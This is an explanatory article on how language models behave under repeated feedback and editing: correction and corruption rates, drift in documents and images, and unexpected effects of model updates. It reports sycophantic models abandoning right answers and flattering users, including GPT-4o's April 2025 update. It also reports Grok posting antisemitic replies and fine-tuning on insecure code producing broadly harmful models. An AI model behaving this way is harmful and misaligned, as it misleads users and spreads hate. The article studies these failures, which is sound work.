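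A long conversation can also cause trouble when the user is adding requirements one at a time rather than correcting mistakes. Suppose a user gives five requirements, one per turn, and the model has a 95% chance of retaining each one through each later turn. It has to retain the first for four turns, the second for three, and so on, for a total of ten, so the chance that all five are still in force at the end is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Choi and colleagues cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, among studies that report lower accuracy and lost instructions over several turns. Giving the model a fresh list of all the requirements, the remedy for cancelled instructions, should help here too.

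### Two rates

In the experiments by Jiang, Choi and their colleagues, nobody challenged a right answer, because the critic knew which answers were right. A user who doesn't know will challenge some right answers too. Let a be the share of answers that are right, c the correction rate and k the corruption rate. After one round, a share 1 − k of the right answers are still right and a share c of the wrong ones have become right:

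next accuracy = a(1 − k) + (1 − a)c

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, right or wrong, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Initially, 66% of the model's answers were right. It corrected 43.2% of the wrong ones and abandoned 13.6% of the right ones, which raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057) to 71.7%.

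If the rates stay the same in later rounds, accuracy stops changing when the gains equal the losses, which happens at

a\* = c / (c + k)

With Lee's figures, this limit is 0.432 / 0.568, or 76.1%. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − c − k, as in the formality example, with c + k as the gain. Accuracy would reach 74.2% after the second round and 75.2% after the third.

The limit doesn't depend on where the model starts. A model with these rates that began at 90% would fall towards 76.1%, so challenging its answers helps only when its accuracy is below that limit. For a challenge to help, the correction rate c must be more than a / (1 − a) times the corruption rate k, where a is the model's current accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiple rises from 3 when 75% of the answers are right to 19 when 95% are.

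Individual answers can keep changing after average accuracy has settled. At 76.1% accuracy, about 10% of all answers would go from wrong to right in each round and another 10% from right to wrong, so the answer to a single question might change back and forth.

### Whether the rates stay constant

The limit depends on both rates staying constant over the rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula, measures the rates in one round and uses them to predict accuracy over five. The predictions were close for eight older models. For Llama 3 8B, both rates hardly changed from round to round, and accuracy approached the same limit whether it started at 0% or 100%. But the model saw only its latest answer each time, without the rest of the conversation, which makes constant rates more likely.

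In the figures from Choi and colleagues, by contrast, the correction rate falls as the conversation builds up. In the mathematics test with described corrections, Qwen fixed 30% of its wrong answers in the first round but only 3% of those remaining in the ninth. At a constant 30%, accuracy would have reached 98%, but it reached 86.2%. The plateaus that Jiang and colleagues found also imply a falling correction rate. Their method never put a right answer at risk, so k was zero, and any constant c above zero would eventually have brought accuracy to 100%.

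The share of remaining errors that a model fixes each round can fall even if the model doesn't change, because the easy errors tend to get fixed first. Suppose half of a model's errors are easy, and in each round it has an 80% chance of fixing each easy error and a 5% chance of fixing each hard one. On average, it fixes 43% of the errors in the first round, 18% of the remaining ones in the second and 8% in the third. Extrapolating from the first round would therefore greatly overestimate how many errors the loop removes.

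Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, suggests that a larger share of stronger models' errors are hard to correct. On 500 mathematics problems, a DeepSeek model that got 94% right fixed only 20% of its errors in three rounds of checking its own work. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which got 66% and 70% right, fixed 68% and 61% of theirs. DeepSeek's figure rests on just 30 errors, but the difference is too large to be chance. Li didn't ask the models to recheck their right answers, so the results give c but not k.

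Reitich tested whether rates measured on one set of questions apply to another. In the main experiment, a Mistral model solved arithmetic problems again after seeing worked solutions by Llama 3.2. Rates from two batches of problems predicted its accuracy on a third batch to within 0.8 points on average. When the third batch contained problems of only one level of complexity, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.7 points. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and replaced 10 right answers with wrong ones. When Llama saw Mistral's solutions instead, it corrected 32 wrong answers and replaced 114 right ones with wrong ones.

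Reitich also chained two different steps, the second of which was a check by a third model. Multiplying the rates measured separately for each step predicted the combined result fairly well, with errors of 2 to 3 points when common cases counted for more than rare ones, and 10 to 17 points when they didn't. None of this tests the same correction over many rounds, but it does mean that the rates depend on the mix of questions and the kind of feedback, both of which can change during a conversation.

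Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, also assume fixed rates when a model repeatedly revises its own answers. Among seven models, only those with corruption rates below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for o4-mini, and fell for the other four, including GPT-5. The two-rate rule is therefore a useful guide to which models gain, though predicting whether accuracy rises or falls is easier than predicting how it changes each round.

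### Whether accepting corrections means giving in

A model that readily accepts corrections may also give in to mistaken ones. Lee's results suggest that this depends on how much room the model has to reason. Lee sent the same challenge each time but varied the maximum length of the reply in tokens.

| Model and test | Longest reply | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
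| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 points |
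| OLMo-2-7B, general knowledge | 256 | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 points |

With short replies, the Qwen models usually had to stop before they finished reasoning, and challenging them didn't help. With long replies, they corrected two to four times as many errors, while the corruption rate rose clearly in only one of the three comparisons. The gains for Qwen are larger than chance would explain, but those for OLMo aren't.

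A simple example separates how often a model changes its answer from how well it can tell right from wrong. Suppose a model changes its answer with probability f, whether or not the answer is right, and picks at random among the other three options. Then k, the chance of losing a right answer, is f, and c, the chance of correcting a wrong one, is f/3. The limit c / (c + k) is therefore 25%, the accuracy of pure guessing, whatever f is. Changing f affects only how quickly accuracy reaches that limit. To raise the limit, c has to grow relative to k. With more room to reason, the ratio of c to k rose from 1.5 to 3.2 for Qwen3-4B on general knowledge, but only from 1.6 to 1.7 for OLMo.

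Some methods appear to change only a model's willingness to change its answers. Lee built a steering direction from the difference between Qwen3-4B's activations when it kept a right answer and when it abandoned one. At one strength, steering reduced the corruption rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Steering had little effect on Qwen3-8B, and on OLMo it did no better than a random direction. The trade-off appeared clearly only in Qwen3-4B, and only when it answered without reasoning first.

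Some evidence suggests that correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones become separate behaviours when a model can reason at length. Lee trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers it would correct. With short replies, the same classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. With long replies, it didn't improve on predictions from the model's confidence alone. But Lee didn't repeat the Qwen steering experiment with long replies, so it isn't known whether steering could then make the model abandon fewer right answers without also making it correct fewer wrong ones.

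A better prompt can also sometimes keep a model from abandoning right answers. Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it. The rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason and did not see similar success, although that test used short replies.

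A model can therefore get better at accepting corrections without getting worse at resisting mistaken ones, unless the change affects only how readily it gives way. Even when it reasoned in long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had been at least 90% confident in. Lee tested only small models, and the user never gave a reason for doubting the answer. A persuasive but wrong argument might make models abandon more right answers.

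### Evidence and the decision to stop

A question like "are you sure?" gives the model little information about its answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) surveyed earlier work and found that models corrected themselves well when they had reliable outside feedback, such as test results. It found no convincing success on general tasks when the only feedback came from a prompted model. Lee's results qualify this conclusion, because a challenge without evidence helped small models that had room to reason, but outside evidence still has a clear advantage.

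In older results that Reitich analyzed, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 mathematics problems right, but only 183 after rechecking its own work. When the researchers used the true answers to choose which answers it should revise, it got 195. It revised only wrong answers in that version, so it must have fixed four of its nine errors.

Even an imperfect check can help a lot. Suppose a program flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the user challenges only those it flags. If Qwen3-4B responds to these challenges at the rates Lee measured, one round corrects 34.6% of all wrong answers (0.8 × 0.432) and corrupts 1.4% of all right ones (0.1 × 0.136). Accuracy then rises from 66% to 76.9% in one round, above the 76.1% limit for challenging every answer. With the check, the limit rises to 96.2%.

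Without such a check, feedback can add more errors than it removes. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. If those rates continued over further rounds, accuracy would approach 16–21%. The model saw its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, and apparently treated the feedback as an instruction to change the answer.

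Each extra round of feedback usually helps less than the one before. In tests of two Qwen models, *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that the first correction brought most of the improvement. When the program accepted only revisions that scored better, later rounds brought no further gain. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming agents that received feedback on their previous attempt. Some agents also began to break functions that had worked. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 95% of the tests of existing functions after one round of feedback, but 90% after two. GPT-5.3-Codex instead improved from 95% to 100%.

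Someone who runs the same loop on many questions can measure the correction and spoiling rates on a sample and stop when the share of answers corrected, (1 − a)c, is no larger than the share spoiled, ak. For Li's DeepSeek model, with 94% of answers right and a first-round correction rate of 17%, even one round raises accuracy only if it spoils less than about 1.1% of the right answers. Each round needs new measurements because the correction rate tends to fall.

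A user with a single question can't measure rates, but can keep earlier versions and return to one of them. *CyberCorrect* automates this. It returns to the previous answer when the estimated error rises noticeably, picks the version with the lowest estimated error when the model alternates between two answers, and never runs more than three rounds. On 440 reasoning tasks with GPT-4, removing the component that decides when to stop lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 76.7%. The share of tasks where a correction made the estimated error worse rose from 8.2% to 17.5%. Allowing a fourth round made almost no difference to accuracy. These rules depend on the program's own estimate of the error, so they can also preserve a wrong answer that looks right.

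Critiques written by models can supply some of the missing evidence, but they can also mislead. When Li gave models their own guesses about where an error lay, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%, but DeepSeek fixed eight of its 30 errors instead of five. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 on its own and 100 when it also saw material written by a Mistral model. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that extra rounds of questions and answers didn't make a model reviewer better at verification.

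For human reviewers, too, a critique's value depends on both the share of errors it helps them catch and the share of right answers it leads them to reject. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and critiques lead a reviewer to catch four more of the ten errors but also to reject another 5% of the right answers, or 4.5 on average. That may still be worthwhile if a missed error does serious harm and a wrongly rejected answer only needs a second look. Counting only the errors caught would overstate the value of such critiques, and the overstatement would grow with the accuracy of the model under review.

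## What builds up over many small edits

Corrections to longer work can damage parts that nobody is checking, unlike feedback that spoils the answer the user asked about. Suppose a user corrects the letter to the landlord a dozen times and the chatbot carries out every request. The tone is now right, but the rent has changed from £1,150 to £1,115, and a demand for repairs within 14 days has become a demand for "prompt" repairs. This build-up of unrequested changes over many edits is called drift. A user will probably notice when a correction fails, because the original error is still there, but drift can build up even when every correction succeeds.

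### Rewriting everything to change a little

Drift is possible because many systems regenerate the whole document or image after each correction. A chatbot asked to change one clause of a tenancy agreement may write out all the other clauses again. Suppose the agreement is 3,000 tokens long and the model copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. After 20 rewrites, the chance that the text is still intact falls to about 0.25%. If the model rewrote only 100 tokens each time, the chance after 20 rewrites would be about 82%.

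Each rewrite also starts from the latest version. If that version has the wrong rent, nothing marks it as an error, and the model will copy it as accurately as it would the right one.

### Documents after twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of damage with edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in meaning is damage. Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and the model started each interaction with no memory of the earlier ones.

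The test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The documents were real and a few thousand tokens long, and the model received related files it didn't need. For each kind of document, a program split the text into its parts and compared them with the original's. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't.

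By this measure, the 19 models lost half of the content on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25%. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the models kept at least 98% of it. Gemini reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. Losses were greater in longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% in those of about 10,000.

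When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, by about 6 percentage points on average. A model that can run code can change one line of a file and leave the rest alone, but these models still often wrote files out directly. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits, and GPT 5.4 for 45%. Many of the tasks also required reorganising the whole document, which is hard to do with small patches. The result doesn't rule out gains from a better editing program or on more local edits.

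The scores measure more than drift. If a model splits the ledger correctly and then merges it badly, some of the loss comes from a failed request, and the score doesn't show which step caused it. The test also counts errors made while reversing edits, which most users don't ask for. On the other hand, a model that carries out only part of an instruction has less to undo, which raises its score. A model that checked the work marked about one step in six as only partly completed. Nobody corrected errors between rounds, so the figures apply only to work without user supervision.

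The losses are probably smaller for the newest models. The score of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before GPT 5.4 (March 2026).

### Why the loss slows down

All the models in the table lost less over ten round trips than they would have if every trip had done the same proportional damage as the first. Claude 4.6 Opus kept 94.2% after one round trip and 73.1% after ten, while steady compounding would have left it with 55% (0.942¹⁰).

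| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | Steady compounding to 20 | Actually kept after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

One reason is that most documents came with fewer than ten possible edits, so the later rounds reused earlier ones. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 repeated a single edit and its reverse ten times. Its score fell 6 points in the first round trip and only 7 more over the next nine, ending at 87.1%. With varied edits to the same documents, it ended at 66.9%, so new kinds of edit cause much of the damage.

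The averages also combine easy cases with hard ones, which can slow the average loss just as it can slow the correction of errors over rounds of feedback. Suppose half of the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 11.6% in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.2%, the same as for Opus, but after ten it is 65%, instead of the 55% it would be if every document lost the same share each time.

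The timing of large failures fits both explanations. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. Such failures caused 86% of Opus's losses. Although the average score falls smoothly, some documents survive several rounds almost intact and then lose a large part at once, unlike the tenancy example, where copying errors build up steadily. In the first round trip, 13.7% of Opus's runs had a critical failure. If that risk had been the same for every document and round trip, 77% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth, but only 49.7% did. The risk must fall as edits repeat, differ greatly between documents, or both.

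Opus's separate drops added up to 30.9 points per run on average, but its final score was only 26.9 points below the original, so later round trips must have restored about 4 points.

Loss can continue even after it slows. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100, even though the later edits were all repeats.

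A model's score after two interactions can be a poor guide to its score after 20. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after two interactions but almost 16 points apart after 20. GPT 5 had critical failures in fewer runs than Kimi after one round trip of two interactions (14.9% against 18.5%), but in more runs after ten round trips (71.5% against 61.3%). One round trip tests a single edit on an undamaged document, so it shows little about how the model handles other edits or its own earlier mistakes. Short tests can still separate strong models from weak ones, as the three models with the highest scores after two interactions also had the highest scores after 20.

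### Images that look good at every step

AI image editors commonly regenerate the whole picture, including the parts that should stay the same. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) repeatedly gave editors the instruction "Make everything unchanged", and the pictures still changed a little each time. They attribute this to the editors being trained on clean pictures. From the second turn onwards, the editors work on their own output, which contains small flaws they haven't learned to handle.

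In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) measured drift separately from failed requests. They applied 252 chains of ten local edits, such as removing an object or changing its colour, to real photographs. Another model then scored the final images from 1 to 5. Two versions of FLUX.2 klein, an open image editor, followed instructions about equally well, scoring 3.31 and 3.10. For leaving everything else unchanged, one scored 3.03 and the other 1.08. A test of instruction-following alone would have missed most of this difference.

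Commercial image editors appear to drift very little in some tests and clearly in others. In ten-edit sessions run by Zhao and colleagues, GPT Image 2 succeeded at every turn in 96% of cases. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with eight edits, in which the same editor's consistency score fell from 8.72 out of 10 after the first turn to 5.81 after the last. The score for Google's Nano Banana Pro fell from 9.79 to 7.51. The results probably differ partly because the judge in the ten-turn test compared each picture with the previous one, while the judge in the eight-turn test compared it with the original. Ten changes can each be small enough to pass the first comparison and still add up to a large change. The edits and judges also differed, and Chen and colleagues gave a chain zero for every turn after a failed one, so their averages include outright failures as well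 as drift.

Image quality is an even less reliable warning sign. In the eight-turn test, the consistency score of Qwen-Image-Edit-Causal, an open editor, fell from 9.21 to 2.41, but its image quality score fell only from 4.18 to 4.06 out of 5.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Banana*, suggest why the pictures can go on looking good. They observed that the regions nobody asked to change gradually took on the generator's usual textures and style. Each picture looked realistic but less like the user's original photograph. For several editors, a measure of how well each turn preserved the background even improved over the session. They hypothesize that once the background is close to the generator's usual style, regenerating it changes little, so the score for each turn rises while the picture stays far from the original. The shrinking edits in GPT-5.5's revisions of scientific abstracts,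 described earlier, also fit this explanation.

Drift depends on how much of an image must be preserved from one edit to the next. Dorfman and colleagues found that existing image editors could maintain quality over long sequences when the edits kept replacing the subject and background. Those edits produce new content instead of repeatedly copying old content.

The round-trip method is less informative for pictures than for text. Laban and colleagues tried it on nine image generators, and the best scored about 30% after 20 interactions. But their edits included repainting a photograph in the style of Van Gogh and then reversing the change. Repainting loses some of the photograph's detail, so even an excellent editor would have to guess at what was lost.

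### Rewriting that settles into a cycle

Repeated rewriting can also end up cycling through a few versions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two wordings. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, "a safeguard" in one round, "a protection" in the next, and then "a safeguard" again.

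To measure the cycle, Wang and colleagues compared each text with the one two rounds earlier:

strength of the cycle = 1 − average difference between version i and version i − 2

The difference is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle therefore scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.60, so the cycles were often approximate.

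Similar cycles appeared when models polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal or translated it back and forth. They also persisted when the researchers alternated between prompts or between models. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrases being reversible, since the old wording is also a valid paraphrase of the new one. Over the rounds, consecutive versions became easier for the models to predict from each other. Part of the regularity may come from the method, because the researchers generated ten candidates each round and kept the most probable one. The models are also older than those in the document tests.

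A cycle like this may explain why GPT 5.4 lost so little when it repeated the same edit and its reverse. After some early damage, the document may reach a form that the model can convert back and forth with little further loss. Laban and colleagues also interpret the result as a stable but imperfect cycle. A new kind of edit can then disrupt the cycle and cause more damage.

### Editing tools that limit drift

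The most direct remedy is to regenerate less. Ye and colleagues built a system that cuts out the part of a picture to be edited, changes it and blends it back in. They tested it on 96 sessions of three edits each, using very large photographs. It scored 0.84 for background similarity, where 1 is perfect, while Nano Banana Pro alone scored 0.72. But the system followed instructions less well, scoring 0.849 against 0.911. In text, editing a passage in place instead of describing the change gives much the same protection to everything before it. Local editing doesn't suit requests to restyle a whole picture or reorganise a whole report.

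Another approach lets the editor regenerate the whole picture and then restores the pixels that hardly changed. This keeps the background fixed without anyone marking it. Dorfman and colleagues compared this method with training on chains of edits and with giving the editor the original photograph at every turn. The table shows each method's score out of 5 after ten edits.

| Version of the editor | Rest of the picture preserved | Instructions followed |
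|---|---|---|
| Original editor | 3.03 | 3.31 |
| Restores nearly unchanged pixels | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| Trained on chains of five edits | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Trained on chains of ten edits | 3.85 | 3.38 |
| Trained on chains of ten edits and shown the original | 4.08 | 2.80 |

Restoring pixels helped a little, but it left pale patches where objects had been, because some pixels that should have changed had changed so little that they were restored too. It also fails when a request should alter most of the picture slightly, as with a change in lighting.

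Showing the editor the original preserved the most, but it also undid changes the user had asked for. One editor turned a blue stool yellow at the third turn, but by the sixth it had made the stool blue again. The original doesn't show which differences the user requested. A tool could provide that information by starting from the original each time and applying the full list of requests at once. Every result would then be one rewrite away from the original instead of ten, but the editor would have to follow a harder instruction. Dorfman and colleagues used this arrangement only in training, where a second model saw the clean original and the full list and guided the editor as it worked through the edits one at a time.

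Chen and colleagues had an image generator draw four stages of an editing session side by side in one picture, so that no stage was made by editing an earlier one. They trained one editing model on these sessions and another on sessions made by applying edits one after another. After eight turns, the first model scored 4.44 out of 10 for consistency and the second scored 3.84. Flaws in chained training examples can thus carry over to the next model, though the model trained on the better data still drifted considerably.

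Training on an editor's own output seems to be the most effective of these remedies for local edits, since in the table it improved preservation without making the editor worse at following instructions. Training on chains of five edits gave only about a third of the improvement that chains of ten did. Zhao and colleagues found that their training carried over to longer sessions. Their training chains typically reached only about four turns, yet the share of ten-turn sessions in which every edit succeeded rose from 3–15% to 38–52%, depending on the editor.

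The two sets of results partly conflict. When Dorfman and colleagues tested one of the editors trained by Zhao and colleagues, it scored only 1.29 for preserving the rest of the picture, compared with 1.08 before that training. Much of this may again be because one test compares pictures with the previous version and the other compares them with the original. Each method also did best on its own team's test, so a developer choosing between them would need a test that neither team had built.

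For documents, a tool can also keep the old versions and let the user compare them. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 30.9 points per run, 26.6 of them to critical failures. If a user caught and reversed every critical failure this way, and the repeated edits then succeeded, the losses would fall to about 4 points. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because it assumes that the user never misses one.

Comparing versions works well when an edit should change only one paragraph, since any change elsewhere is suspicious. It is less useful when the model has reorganised the whole document, because almost everything shows up as changed. Missing content may still be obvious from the length, but for the two Claude models, only 22% to 27% of the damage was missing content, and the rest was content that was present but wrong.

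Using another model to compare versions isn't yet reliable. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge how closely damaged documents matched the originals. Where the two versions were of similar length, its judgements explained less than a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. Checks written for the type of document, such as confirming that a reorganised ledger has the same number of entries and the same total, are more reliable. Someone has to decide in advance what must stay the same, and the check should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version.

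## What small updates to a deployed model can do

A developer who corrects a model by training it further changes the model for everyone, so any damage can also affect people whose requests have nothing to do with the correction.

### How developers update a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it trained the model to imitate ideal answers and then used reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Engineers often test many minor adjustments separately and then combine them into one new version.

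Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores well, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model:

objective = average reward − β × average of log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to a reply written by the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For two possible replies to the same prompt, the best trade-off is

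log-odds after training = log-odds before + (difference in reward) / β

Suppose a flattering reply and a frank one are equally likely at first, and the flattering one gets 0.6 more reward. With β = 1, the probability of flattery rises to 65%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.75%, so a weak penalty can turn a small difference in reward into near-certainty. The curve has the same S-shape as the response to evidence in a prompt. Real training usually stops short of this optimum.

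OpenAI then runs automated tests, has experts try the new version by hand, and checks its safety. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

Tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose the log-odds that a model picks the second of two replies are a weighted sum of 10,000 internal features, each equal to 1 or −1. An update changes every weight by 0.001, up or down. On an input whose features all match the signs of those changes, the log-odds rise by 10, which is enough to take them from −5 to 5 and the probability of the second reply from 0.7% to 99.3%. On an unrelated input, the changes mostly cancel and the log-odds typically move by about 0.1, so tests on unrelated inputs alone would show almost no effect.

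The penalty doesn't rule this out, because it limits the average change over all prompts. Suppose the probability of a harmful reply rises from 1% to 90% on one prompt in 1,000, and nothing else changes. The average log ratio is 3.8 on those prompts but 0.0038 overall. Changing a 50/50 split between two harmless replies to 54.4/45.6 on every prompt would give the same average, so both updates incur the same small penalty.

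A rare kind of prompt can still affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. If each user sent one message, a kind of prompt that made up one in 1,000 messages would appear 500,000 times.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

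The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

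A made-up example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 3 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 1.2 points. The table uses the formula above with β = 0.5 and equal starting odds.

| Changes included | Reward for flattery minus reward for frankness | Probability of flattery after training |
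|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0.2% |
| Any one | −1.8 | 2.7% |
| Any two | −0.6 | 23% |
| All three | 0.6 | 77% |

Each change alone adds about 2.4 percentage points. An engineer who added up the three results would expect about 7.5%, but the three changes together give 77%. OpenAI published no such figures, and fresher data or memory might not act through the reward. OpenAI also describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the combined effect is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation.

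The account is clearer about the testing. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Those reactions were a poor way to detect sycophancy, since people may well approve of a model that flatters them.

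OpenAI watched early use for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and one of the lessons it listed was that no launch is small.

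### The Grok instructions of July 2025

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that changing it can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. This can fix a problem fast, as with GPT-4o, but a mistake in the prompt can reach users just as fast.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without being prompted to. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot unexpectedly added outdated instructions. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.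 xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

xAI looked for the cause through experiments, including ablations, in which engineers remove parts of the instructions and see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three instructions to Grok: to be blunt and not fear offending people who are politically correct; to reflect the tone, context and language of the post; and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values in some circumstances, and to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

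An instruction to match the tone of a post does little harm in a polite thread but a great deal in a hateful one, so a test that averages results over ordinary posts could miss the harm.

In its statement, xAI blamed only the outdated instructions. Fortune reported that xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's instructions that week, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well supported. One of the lines that xAI blamed has a similar theme, so the deliberate change may have contributed too, although xAI did not say so in its statement.

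Both companies could undo their updates because they knew what had changed. OpenAI had a saved copy of the earlier model, and xAI could delete the extra instructions, so neither had to find a new correction to cancel the old one.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Sycophancy was at least related to what OpenAI had changed, but in emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

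The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational version is the more informative comparison, because it evidently shows that flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. One explanation is that a malicious or careless assistant would give people flawed code without telling them, so the examples strengthen that whole character and not just one coding habit.

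Turner and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect in a simpler setting and reported a sharp transition from good to bad behaviour during training. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition called a rank-1 adapter, which changes a grid of weights using one row and one column of numbers. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, those 10,000 numbers determine the change to all 25 million weights. If the transition is real, a developer who checks the model just before the transition will see little sign of what a few more training steps would do.

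### The dispute over sudden transitions

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested both the transition and an earlier claim that a little good data quickly repairs the damage. They used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe answer and a risky one. They trained one copy of the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and another on safe, risky, then safe answers. This design can show whether earlier training has a lasting effect, known as hysteresis, such as making a recovered model easier or harder to corrupt a second time.

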